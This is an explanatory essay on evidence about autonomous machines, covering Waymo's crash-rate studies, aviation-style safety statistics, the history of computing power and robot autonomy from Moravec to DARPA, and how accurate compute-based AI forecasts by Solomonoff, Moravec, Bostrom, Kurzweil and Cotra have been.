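In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison of driverless and human crash rates, using 56.7 million driverless miles and estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They sorted the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). eWeek reports that the driverless cars had 96 percent fewer intersection crashes, 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes and 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The last figure is the least certain because serious crashes are rare, and all three figures come from researchers whose employer benefits from a good result.

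The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund. Crash records are biased because driverless-car companies must report even a scraped underside to the federal government, while more than half of human drivers' crashes go unreported, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). To correct for this, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only the 22 percent for which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police.

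That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.3 per million. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles, or 4.1 per million. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower, and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower.

The result depends on the researchers' judgement, but it isn't very sensitive to it. Even if they should have counted twice as many Waymo crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 37 percent below the human one. Differences between cities matter more. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* gives reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human rate, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, and an average human driver would have had about two such crashes over that distance. Collision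 Repair Mag notes that the comparison leaves out freeways, which Waymo didn't use at the time.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but that explains little of the difference in injury claims between them and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for people driving recent cars with modern safety features.

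Waymo's safety results don't apply to other companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found that Waymo crashed less often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Cruise crashed considerably more often. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies hadn't published their mileage.

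The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary and injury crashes than human drivers do on the city streets they serve, but it is harder to establish whether they cause fewer deaths.

### What it takes to prove that a machine is safe

Aviation regulators ask for more than a good record. For a large airliner, any failure that could destroy the aircraft must be so unlikely that engineers expect it less than once in a billion flight hours. The number has a simple origin. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million hours, and roughly a tenth came from faulty systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this severity and shared the risk equally among them:

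(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1 in a billion.

No manufacturer can show this by flying. If failures happen at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below r, a tester needs enough hours for that chance to drop to 5 percent. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / r ≈ 3 / r.

| What the tester wants to show | Rate to beat | Failure-free distance or time needed |
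| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers | 4.1 per million miles | about 730,000 miles |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers | 1.13 per 100 million miles | about 265 million miles |
| An airliner system that meets the rule | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The human death rate is the American figure for 2018 from *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). The 3 billion hours for the airliner equal more than thirty years of flying by all the world's airliners, so manufacturers combine thousands of hours of test flights with analysis. They list the ways each part can fail, calculate how failures could combine, and add redundant parts until the total risk is low enough.

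The analysis can fail if the list is incomplete or an assumption is wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification with software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Software that learns from examples makes the analysis harder, because engineers can't list in advance every image that a neural network might misread.

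The American federal government doesn't test how well a driverless car drives before it goes on the road, and states such as California issue permits in stages, so companies can collect much of their evidence of how well the cars drive while carrying passengers. This works partly because a car in trouble can usually stop, unlike an aircraft in flight.

Waymo's 270 million miles would be just about enough to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers if no one had died in a crash involving its driverless cars. At least two such crashes had been fatal by the end of 2025, in both cases after someone else hit the Waymo car from behind. Counting both raises the number of miles needed from 3/r, where r is the human death rate per mile, to about 6.3/r, or 560 million. The human rate also includes fast rural roads that Waymo doesn't use, so a fair comparison for city streets could need a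 different number. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so its older miles are weaker evidence about its current cars.

Larger companies can gather such evidence much sooner. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported early in 2026, driving 265 million miles takes about 15 months. A newcomer with 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12 years. More computing power lets companies simulate more miles, but they still need real driving to find out whether the simulator includes the situations that kill people.

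## Is growing computing power what made machines more autonomous?

Machines that find their way by sight need a lot of computing power, but computing power has rarely been enough by itself. Robots improved quickly in the 1990s once they had better computers, and driving software improves in a regular way when its developers train it with more computation. But an American programme of the 1980s paid for faster computers and failed to deliver two of the three AI systems it had promised. Some later advances in self-driving came within months, too quickly for better chips to be the cause.

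### Thirty years at one MIPS

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the strongest case that growing computing power made machines more autonomous. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one simple step such as adding two numbers. Moravec estimates that general computer power grew a hundred-thousandfold from 1960 to 1990, while the computers that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. Research groups had used the gains to buy cheaper machines, and more of them, instead of faster ones. By 1990 a 1 MIPS computer cost only $1,000, so there was little left to save, and further gains went into speed. AI programs had about 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

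Robots followed the same pattern. Around 1980, the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera, took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. In the 1990s, robots mapped office corridors as they moved, and experimental vehicles drove long distances mostly by themselves. Robots improved when their own computers became faster, whereas they should have improved steadily from 1960 if general progress in electronics had been enough. This timing supports Moravec's case better than the fact that computing power and autonomy both increased.

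A rough calculation shows why speed mattered so much. Five hours at 1 MIPS is 18 billion instructions. A computer of 1,000 MIPS does the same work in 18 seconds, so a program that was far too slow to be useful could guide a robot at walking pace. Moravec matched each level of computing power to what robot vision could do with it:

| Computing power | What a vision program can do |
| --- | --- |
| 1 MIPS | follow a white line |
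| 10 MIPS | follow a patch of grey shades, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
| 100 MIPS | follow a road |
| 1,000 MIPS | build a rough three-dimensional map |
| 10,000 MIPS | find objects in a cluttered pile |

The last row is an extrapolation. Programs could already find objects in a pile, but they needed about an hour at 10 MIPS. The same work would take 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS. Moravec also chose the milestones after most of them had happened, and cameras and programming methods improved in the same years.

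Not everyone in the field agreed that hardware was the obstacle. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought computers were already fast enough and that AI instead needed a few theoretical breakthroughs.

### An experiment with driving models

An experiment at Waymo comes closer than the history of robots to showing what happens when only computing power changes. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models of the same basic design on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each model was given five seconds of traffic and predicted how eight road users would move over the next eleven seconds. It built each path from a fixed list of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence from words.

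The researchers used seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Within each budget they tried models of different sizes to find the best one. The prediction error of the best models closely followed the curve

error = E + a × C^(−b),

where C is the training compute, a and b are positive numbers fitted to the data, and E is the error that would remain however much compute the developers used. Under this formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the error above E.

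Driving is harder than predicting a recorded drive, because a driving model's mistakes affect the situations it faces next. The researchers therefore gave the models a short extra round of training to follow a route and tested them in a simulator. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible plans, and the software chose one and carried out its first tenth of a second. A 30-second drive counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than a human driver had. The number of failures also fell in a regular way as training compute rose.

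This is better evidence than Moravec's because the design of the models stayed the same while the compute changed, although the amount of data changed too. The researchers estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. A company with a bigger computer but no more recordings would gain less.

The simulator also measured how closely the software imitated human drivers, which is not quite the same as how safely it drove. At the largest compute budgets, prediction error was already falling more slowly. Baniodeh and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining error came from unpredictable traffic or limited data. They also warned that, for some of their measures, a 100-fold range of compute is too narrow to establish a scaling law.

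At the same training compute, the best driving model had about a fiftieth as many parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training) as the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car. The study's figures imply that its largest training run took a few times 10²⁰ operations, roughly a million times fewer than Grok 4's. So these gains in driving didn't depend on record-setting training runs.

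### The Strategic Computing programme

Between 1983 and 1993, the US defense research agency DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research to try to achieve machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). The agency planned to develop better chips, use them in faster computers, and run AI software on those computers. The resulting machines would carry out ten billion instructions a second and "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". DARPA commissioned this history but later stopped funding it, and Roland writes that he reached his own conclusions.

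Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop the technology first and let uses emerge. But Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would pay only for something it could picture. The programme therefore promised an application to each of three military services, according to *Computer technology*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology.

| Application | Intended user | Aim | Result |
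| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | scout a battlefield without a driver | followed roads in tests, cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | advise a fighter pilot during a mission | worked in simulations, never entered service |
| Battle management | Navy | help staff plan fleet operations | in use at Pearl Harbor by 1987 |

The land vehicle depended most on faster hardware. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA thought the vehicle would need a computer that could carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, when ordinary designs managed 30 or 40 million. In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road in 1,060 seconds, an average of about 3.5 kilometres an hour. It soon went faster, but its vision remained unreliable. Roland and Shiman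 report that shadows, dirt on the road and low autumn sun on the polished pebbles in the tarmac confused it.

The engineers also found that no single road-following program worked everywhere. One worked only on flat ground, and another handled hills but not curves. A third handled curves but ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers. This was the only one of the three failures that a faster computer would obviously have fixed.

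Public demonstrations made matters worse. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, spent much of its time preparing for them, and one of its obstacle-avoidance programs worked on the demonstration road but not in a parking lot. DARPA spent more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army had shown little interest in a robot scout, and DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988.

The Pilot's Associate is stronger evidence that speed was not enough. In March 1988 it took 180 minutes to work through a 30-minute simulated flight, which was six times too slow. Its developers expected new computers to make it fast enough within a few years, and the Good Science Project finds that computers did advance about as fast as the planners had hoped. But the software still couldn't reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would lead. Its several separate programs, each with its own goal,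 also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice.

The Navy's system cut some planning jobs from 15 hours to 90 minutes. Its developers installed it next to the operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data that the staff received, and improved it as officers tried it out. Its task was also easier than the land vehicle's, because it didn't involve identifying what was ahead from camera images.

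Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, despite some remarkable technical successes. This doesn't refute Moravec, because computers were still far slower than the land vehicle's planners had thought necessary when DARPA cancelled it. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of the history, suggests that it was too early for many of the goals.

Later events support that reading. DARPA had also paid Carnegie Mellon to build a smaller series of test vehicles called Navlab. In 1995 one of them steered itself for about 98 percent of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and brake. Moravec estimated that the long Navlab drives took about 100 MIPS.

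### Moravec's paradox

Long division is harder than crossing a room for people, but easier for computers. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who remarked in 1988 that it was easier to make computers play draughts like an adult than see and move like a one-year-old.

Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, uses evolution to explain why early computers were much better at arithmetic than at seeing and moving. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die. Arithmetic is so recent that the brain has no special equipment for it, and people use billions of brain cells to process about one digit a second. The computers of the 1950s could therefore do the work of thousands of clerks. But when researchers connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms, the machines took hours to find and grasp a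 few wooden blocks.

Moravec put a number on the difficulty by comparing computers with the retina, the layer at the back of the eye that detects edges and movement before any signal reaches the brain. It covers about a million points of the image ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each point, so matching the retina takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

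A 1-MIPS computer was therefore a thousand times too slow for just the first stage of seeing. Moravec later scaled the 1,000-MIPS figure up to the whole brain to forecast when computers would match it.

If this explanation is right, the paradox supports the case for computing power, because seeing feels easy only to an animal that already has the equipment for it. But then faster computers should have produced capable robots, which we can check against Moravec's own predictions. In 2000 he thought that robots able to do almost any simple chore might arrive by 2010, with computers of 5,000 MIPS. *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003) changed this to 2020 and 10,000 MIPS. Desktop processors passed 10,000 MIPS within a few years, but nobody had built such a robot by 2020, so the hardware he asked for was not enough.

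The paradox also helps to explain why machines could fly by instrument readings long before they could do housework.

### Sensors, methods and data

Moravec's laboratory gained as much from a better method as from faster computers. In the 1980s it built flat maps from noisy sensor readings by dividing the floor into squares and adding up the evidence that each was empty or occupied. Three-dimensional maps were expected to be much better but needed too much calculation. In 1992 Moravec found ways to build them with about a hundredth of the calculation. Computers would have had to speed up from 10 to 1,000 MIPS to give the same gain.

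Better sensors can also reduce the calculation a robot has to do. A robot with two cameras must work out distances by comparing two pictures. In the early 2000s many research robots instead carried a laser scanner made by the German company Sick. The scanner swept through 180 degrees in quarter-degree steps and measured about 720 distances directly, to within centimetres. Moravec called it the most effective solution then available for robots that move around freely, though it cost about $5,000 and missed anything above or below its beam.

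More computing power made automatic learning practical. Programmers wrote every rule by hand at 1 MIPS, but at 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable numbers that automatic learning set them better than people could. Faster computers were not enough, however, because learning also needs examples. Sphinx II, a speech recogniser that Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992, had to learn from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

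DARPA's desert races for driverless vehicles suggest how much these other factors can matter. In March 2004 the best entry travelled about 7 miles of a 142-mile course. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a different 132-mile course. Computers could have become perhaps twice as fast in those nineteen months, while the best distance rose nearly twentyfold. The teams also had time to test their vehicles and improve their software, and the winner, from Stanford University, used machine learning to judge which ground was safe to drive on.

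### Weight, electricity and cost

A drone's computer drains the same battery that keeps it in the air. Suppose a small drone uses 100 watts to hover and has a 50 watt-hour battery, so it can fly for 30 minutes. Adding a 15-watt computer cuts this to 26 minutes. An H100 chip can draw 700 watts. Even if the drone could lift the chip and its cooling, hovering while running the chip at that power would empty the battery in less than four minutes.

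Cost set a similar limit on the early robots. Supercomputers in the 1980s were much faster than 1 MIPS, and Moravec thought mobile robots might have advanced sooner with them. But supercomputer time cost at least $500 an hour, while the human driver a robot might replace cost about $10 an hour. Fast computers were no use to robot builders until they became cheap, so the price of computing matters more for automation than the speed of the best machine.

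Training a neural network on one machine and running it on another can ease both limits. Moravec predicted in 1998 that large computers at a factory would process the training examples, and manufacturers would copy the finished program into many robots with modest processors. Modern drones and cars that run trained neural networks depend on this arrangement, so their designers can benefit from the rapid growth in training compute.

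### Why adoption can lag behind ability

A machine that works in a laboratory may still sell poorly. In 2000 Moravec wrote that commercial robots tended to use techniques about a decade after researchers first tried them. Most transport robots in factories still followed wires under the floor, a method from the 1960s, even though laying the wires could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Newer robots could navigate by walls and doorways, but customers lost interest when they learned that every change of route required a specialist. Customers also expected robots to run for about six months without a serious mistake, and sent back robots that got stuck or ran over employees' feet after a month of working well.

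The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton University, make a general argument of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and adopting those products. Even if methods improve fast, companies must still make the products reliable, and people must change how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades too, and more slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

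Driverless taxis fit this argument well. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 and served 14 cities in 2026. Automation may take even longer to spread among aircraft, since owners keep them for decades. The King Air that landed itself near Denver, for example, was 41 years old.

The best reply is that some important uses of AI need very few adopters. A robotaxi company has to buy cars, win permits and satisfy passengers in each city, but a company that develops AI can use its newest model in its own research without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. The scenario *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, depends on AI companies doing this. AI software can also reach people through computers and phones they already own.

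Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is more convincing than the reply for machines that move through the physical world, but less convincing for software. In both cases, adoption is a poor measure of ability, since a city may have no driverless taxis only because its laws forbid them.

### Are uncrewed aircraft evidence about AI?

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much an observation should change a forecast. It can be written with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

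new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true / chance of the observation if it is false).

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that broadly capable AI will arrive within ten years. The odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. This person then learns that uncrewed aircraft have spread to many more armed forces.

The aircraft would be very likely to spread if broadly capable AI were near, say 95 percent. They would be almost as likely to spread if such AI were far away, say 90 percent, because of satellite navigation, cheap sensors, radio links and wars. The new odds are 0.43 × 0.95 / 0.90 = 0.45, so the probability that such AI is near rises from 30 to 31 percent.

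All these numbers are invented, but the conclusion depends mainly on the two chances being close together. Collecting more examples doesn't help much either. If ten countries buy drones, their purchases have common causes, so a forecaster who treats each one as separate evidence would be wrong to raise the probability to 42 percent. Once the forecaster knows that drones are cheap and useful in war, the tenth purchase is hardly surprising on either view.

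AI software flying a dogfight in a real F-16 is better evidence of fast AI progress than a remotely piloted Predator, because it would be less likely if AI were progressing slowly. But the software did only one task, which its developers had prepared it for.

### Observations that would be more informative

A better test is whether a machine succeeds in an unfamiliar setting without retraining. Engineers can make a narrow system reliable by fixing its faults one by one in a single setting. Moravec describes robots that worked for years without a fault on prearranged routes, but similar robots could become confused when someone moved a bar code or blocked a corridor. This kind of reliability is weak evidence that a machine could manage elsewhere.

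Suppose that success in unfamiliar settings has a 60 percent chance if broadly capable AI is near and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. With the same starting point of 30 percent, the results would be:

| Observation | Chance if such AI is near | Chance if it isn't | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncrewed aircraft spread | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| Machines succeed in unfamiliar settings | 60% | 20% | 56% |
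| Machines fail in unfamiliar settings | 40% | 80% | 18% |

The test is useful partly because a failure would also change the forecast. These numbers are invented too. Someone who thinks driving has little to do with other kinds of intelligence should set the two probabilities closer together.

For a driverless car, the test could be a city that its developers have neither mapped nor used in training. The researchers would count crashes and requests for remote help per mile, and compare these rates with the car's record in its usual city. For the racing drone Swift, the test would be a new track with different lighting and no practice. A single program that could control several kinds of machine would be more impressive still, because its developers couldn't have tuned it for just one.

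A fall in human help would also be informative. If Waymo's cars went 2,000 miles between stops for remote assistance instead of about 200, on the same mix of streets, that would be direct evidence that the software was handling more situations by itself, whereas a tenfold increase in the number of cars would not be.

Researchers could also repeat Waymo's scaling experiment and test the models only on cities missing from the training data. If failures there fell steadily as training compute rose, that would be much better evidence than any count of drones that computing power makes machines more autonomous.

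## How accurate have forecasts based on computing power been?

Forecasters have usually predicted computer hardware better than AI. Several named the right decade, and sometimes almost the right year, for computers to match an estimate of the brain's speed. Most of their dates for AI itself were wrong, haven't arrived yet, or covered so many years that almost any outcome would fit. Hardware and AI predictions need separate scores, because a forecaster can be right about chips and wrong about what people will manage to do with them.

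### Solomonoff's milestones

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff tried to estimate when AI would arrive from the falling cost of computing. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million, and assumed that the cost would keep halving every four years. By 2025, after ten halvings, it would be about 1,000 times lower. Ten thousand such machines, roughly equal to the world's creative computer scientists, would then cost $100 million instead of $100 billion.

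After that he expected the machines to speed up their own improvement. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

dc/dt = R × x and d(ln x)/dt = A × c.

R is yearly spending on the machines as a share of what it costs to equal the human community, and A is 0.173, which gives a doubling every four years while c stays at 1. More artificial scientists make the price of computing fall faster, so the same money buys more of them. With spending of $10 million a year, R is 0.1 and c becomes infinite in the equations after 11 years, in about 2036. Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those 11 years was very likely.

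He expected computing to get cheaper much more slowly than it did. Its cost halved about every 20 months, which over forty years makes it 17 million times cheaper, rather than the 1,000 times he forecast. Nobody can check his starting price of $10 million, because he never said how many calculations a second a brain performs. He added in an afterthought that this price might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10.

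Solomonoff thought the critical step in AI was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anything from 1 to 50 years. He expected machines that could improve themselves, and machines that could read almost any English text, to follow in another five or ten years, and a machine with near-human ability in fields such as mathematics a few years after that. The essay's transcriber calculates that this puts the last milestone between 2001 and 2055. Language models can now read almost any English text, which is well inside the window he gave, but that window is half a century wide and would have been hard to miss. They gained this ability without anyone first finding the general theory he thought was necessary.

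### How fast is a brain?

Later forecasters put a number on the brain. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, started from his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina and scaled it up by volume. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS,

or 10¹⁴ instructions a second. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much calculation per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers can imitate whole groups of neurons efficiently instead of simulating each one.

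Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, so Deep Blue was equivalent at chess to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to the game. This is a weak check, because nobody has measured that fraction, and someone who believed the brain was ten times faster could have chosen a three-hundredth.

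Moravec's own estimate had grown a hundredfold by then. In his 2004 account of his predictions, he recalls getting 10¹² operations a second in the 1970s by comparing the brain's switching with that of computer circuits. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina to the whole brain by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He then scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴. His predicted date hardly changed. In the 1980s he expected enough power in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030, and in 1998 he expected it in a $1,000 computer before 2030.

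One reason is that Moravec thought computing was improving faster than before. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) gives a doubling time of two years up to the 1970s, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the late 1990s. If computing power doubles every year, a tenfold mistake in estimating the brain's computing power changes the forecast date by only 3.3 years. Such a forecast can therefore look much more precise than anyone's knowledge of the brain.

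Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then starting his career, used Moravec's figure as a lower estimate. For an upper one, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, counted the signals passing between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 connections each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷,

which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹², so the unrounded figure was 17.3 doublings away. With a doubling every 12 months, supercomputers would get there in 2015, and with one every 18 months, in 2024. The same two rates gave 2004 and 2008 for Moravec's figure.

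Both hardware forecasts were correct. Bostrom noted in a postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005. Supercomputers passed his upper estimate between 2018 and 2020. The postscript also said that the Blue Brain project in Switzerland had begun simulating individual neurons in great detail, and that simulating a whole brain at that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is higher than his upper estimate.

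| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | First supercomputer to reach it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | ASCI Red, 1996 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Tianhe-2, 2013 |
| Bostrom's upper estimate | 10¹⁷ | Summit, 2018 |
| Blue Brain's level of detail | 2 × 10¹⁹ | none by late 2025 |

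The supercomputer speeds are for 64-bit arithmetic. AI chips use shorter numbers and are much faster. At 8 bits, the 1.5 million H100 equivalents in Colossus 2 have a peak of about 3 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is 150 times the highest estimate in the table and 30 million times Moravec's.

Moravec's forecast, which was about cheap machines, has also held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for games, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁴ calculations a second on 32-bit numbers. The card needs the rest of a computer to run, and many buyers paid more than the list price, but Moravec's "before 2030" looks right for speed.

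Moravec's forecast looks wrong for memory. He estimated that a brain holds about 100 million megabytes, and he expected machines to have roughly one megabyte for every MIPS. The RTX 5090 has 32,000 megabytes, about 1/3,000 of his estimate for a brain.

Moravec's forecast also got the decade right despite a mistake about the growth rate, because it allowed more time than his rate required. AI programs had about 500 MIPS in 1998, so reaching 100 million MIPS would take 17.6 doublings. At the yearly doubling Moravec saw at the time, that would happen in 2016, compared with 2029 at one doubling every 21 months.

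### When would the software be ready?

Hardware reached Moravec's estimate in 2005, but human-level AI did not arrive. In October of that year, Bostrom wrote that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This doesn't contradict his original paper, which allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get machines as fast as the best supercomputers and treated software as a separate problem.

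For the software, Bostrom made what he called a "wild guess" that in 15 years, or by 2012, neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's basic principles for engineers to copy them. Neural networks did begin to dominate AI in 2012, after one called AlexNet easily won an image-recognition contest, but the matching date was a coincidence. AlexNet's developers hadn't copied newly discovered principles of the brain. They trained it with backpropagation, a method from before the 1990s that works backwards from each error to adjust the network's connections. Bostrom had written that this method worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but didn't scale well, whereas AlexNet had about 650,000.

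Bostrom's paper made a case that AI much smarter than people would exist by 2033. In 2008 he clarified that he put the probability below 50 percent, so if no such AI exists by then, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast.

Moravec compared progress in AI to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic was in the lowlands and already under water, chess and proving theorems were in the foothills, and the high peaks were social interaction, moving around and coordinating hand and eye. In 1998, he expected the flood to cover the peaks by 2048. That is still more than twenty years away, but progress on these skills has been uneven. Chatbots hold fluent conversations while robots still struggle with ordinary housework, and he could not have predicted that order from computing power alone.

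### Kurzweil's dates and his scores

Kurzweil published his forecasts in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first book, he estimated that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted that a computer costing about $6,000 in 2019 money would match it that year. The blog post *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019) compares this prediction with Apple's iMac Pro, whose fastest version cost more than $10,000 and was over 1,000 times too slow.

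A desktop Mac is a poor test, since graphics cards do far more calculations per dollar. Five of Nvidia's best gaming cards cost about $6,000 in 2019 and together did about 7 × 10¹³ calculations a second on 32-bit numbers, which was almost 300 times too slow. At one doubling every 21 months, closing that gap would take 14 years, so the forecast would come true in about 2033. The 2005 book lowered the requirement to 10¹⁶ calculations a second but predicted that $1,000 would buy that speed by around 2020, which was also a few hundred times too optimistic.

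Kurzweil also made many predictions about how people would use computers. Volunteers on the forum LessWrong scored his 1999 predictions for 2009 and found them about evenly divided between right and wrong. For 2019, 34 volunteers judged 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

| Judgement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
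| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

The volunteers rated his predictions about virtual reality lowest. He had expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people couldn't tell whether the other person was in the room. He did well on privacy, where he foresaw strong encryption and databases that record nearly everything a person does. Two of his failed predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, came true for a while in 2020 because of a pandemic, though the technology had been good enough for years.

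Kurzweil gave himself a much higher score for 2009, 86 percent. Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil*, the earlier LessWrong exercise, suggested reasons for the gap. Some predictions were vague, so a generous judge could call them true and a strict one false. Others may have been unclear, and a judge who misunderstands a prediction will usually mark it wrong. Many of the predictions can also come true late. For example, few people talked to software as a companion in 2019, but the habit became common a few years later.

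Lateness matters here because timing was supposed to be the method's strength. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil says he began studying rates of change because technology companies so often fail by getting their timing wrong.

Kurzweil's best-known AI forecast is still unresolved. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. In 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people talk for five minutes with both a human and an AI model. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of person, participants judged it to be the human 73 percent of the time. This forecast has held up far better than Kurzweil's hardware dates, although he has a bet on a much harder version of the test, with hours of questioning.

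### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked when developers could afford the training compute for AI that would transform the economy, rather than when a computer would run as fast as a brain. She made several guesses at the total required, which she called biological anchors. One was based on the brain's speed and the length of a childhood, and another on all the calculation done by animal brains during evolution. She weighted the guesses, projected how fast effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow, and got a median date of around 2050.

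*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reviews the assumptions behind Cotra's forecast. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, which is impressive for a forecast made before ChatGPT. But she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, while the later estimate is about 200 percent. Overall, she expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 each year, and it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

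After six years, the first rate gives growth of about 2,200 times and the second about 1.5 million times, which differ by a factor of almost 700. Part of this gap comes from projections of companies' plans, so the exact number will change.

Cotra had warned that she'd spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 percent a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers find it easier to improve on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities she cared about. The adjustment was reasonable, but it made her estimate less accurate. Even the unadjusted rate would have been far too low, because AlexNet's performance was easy to match by then and researchers had more room to improve on harder tasks.

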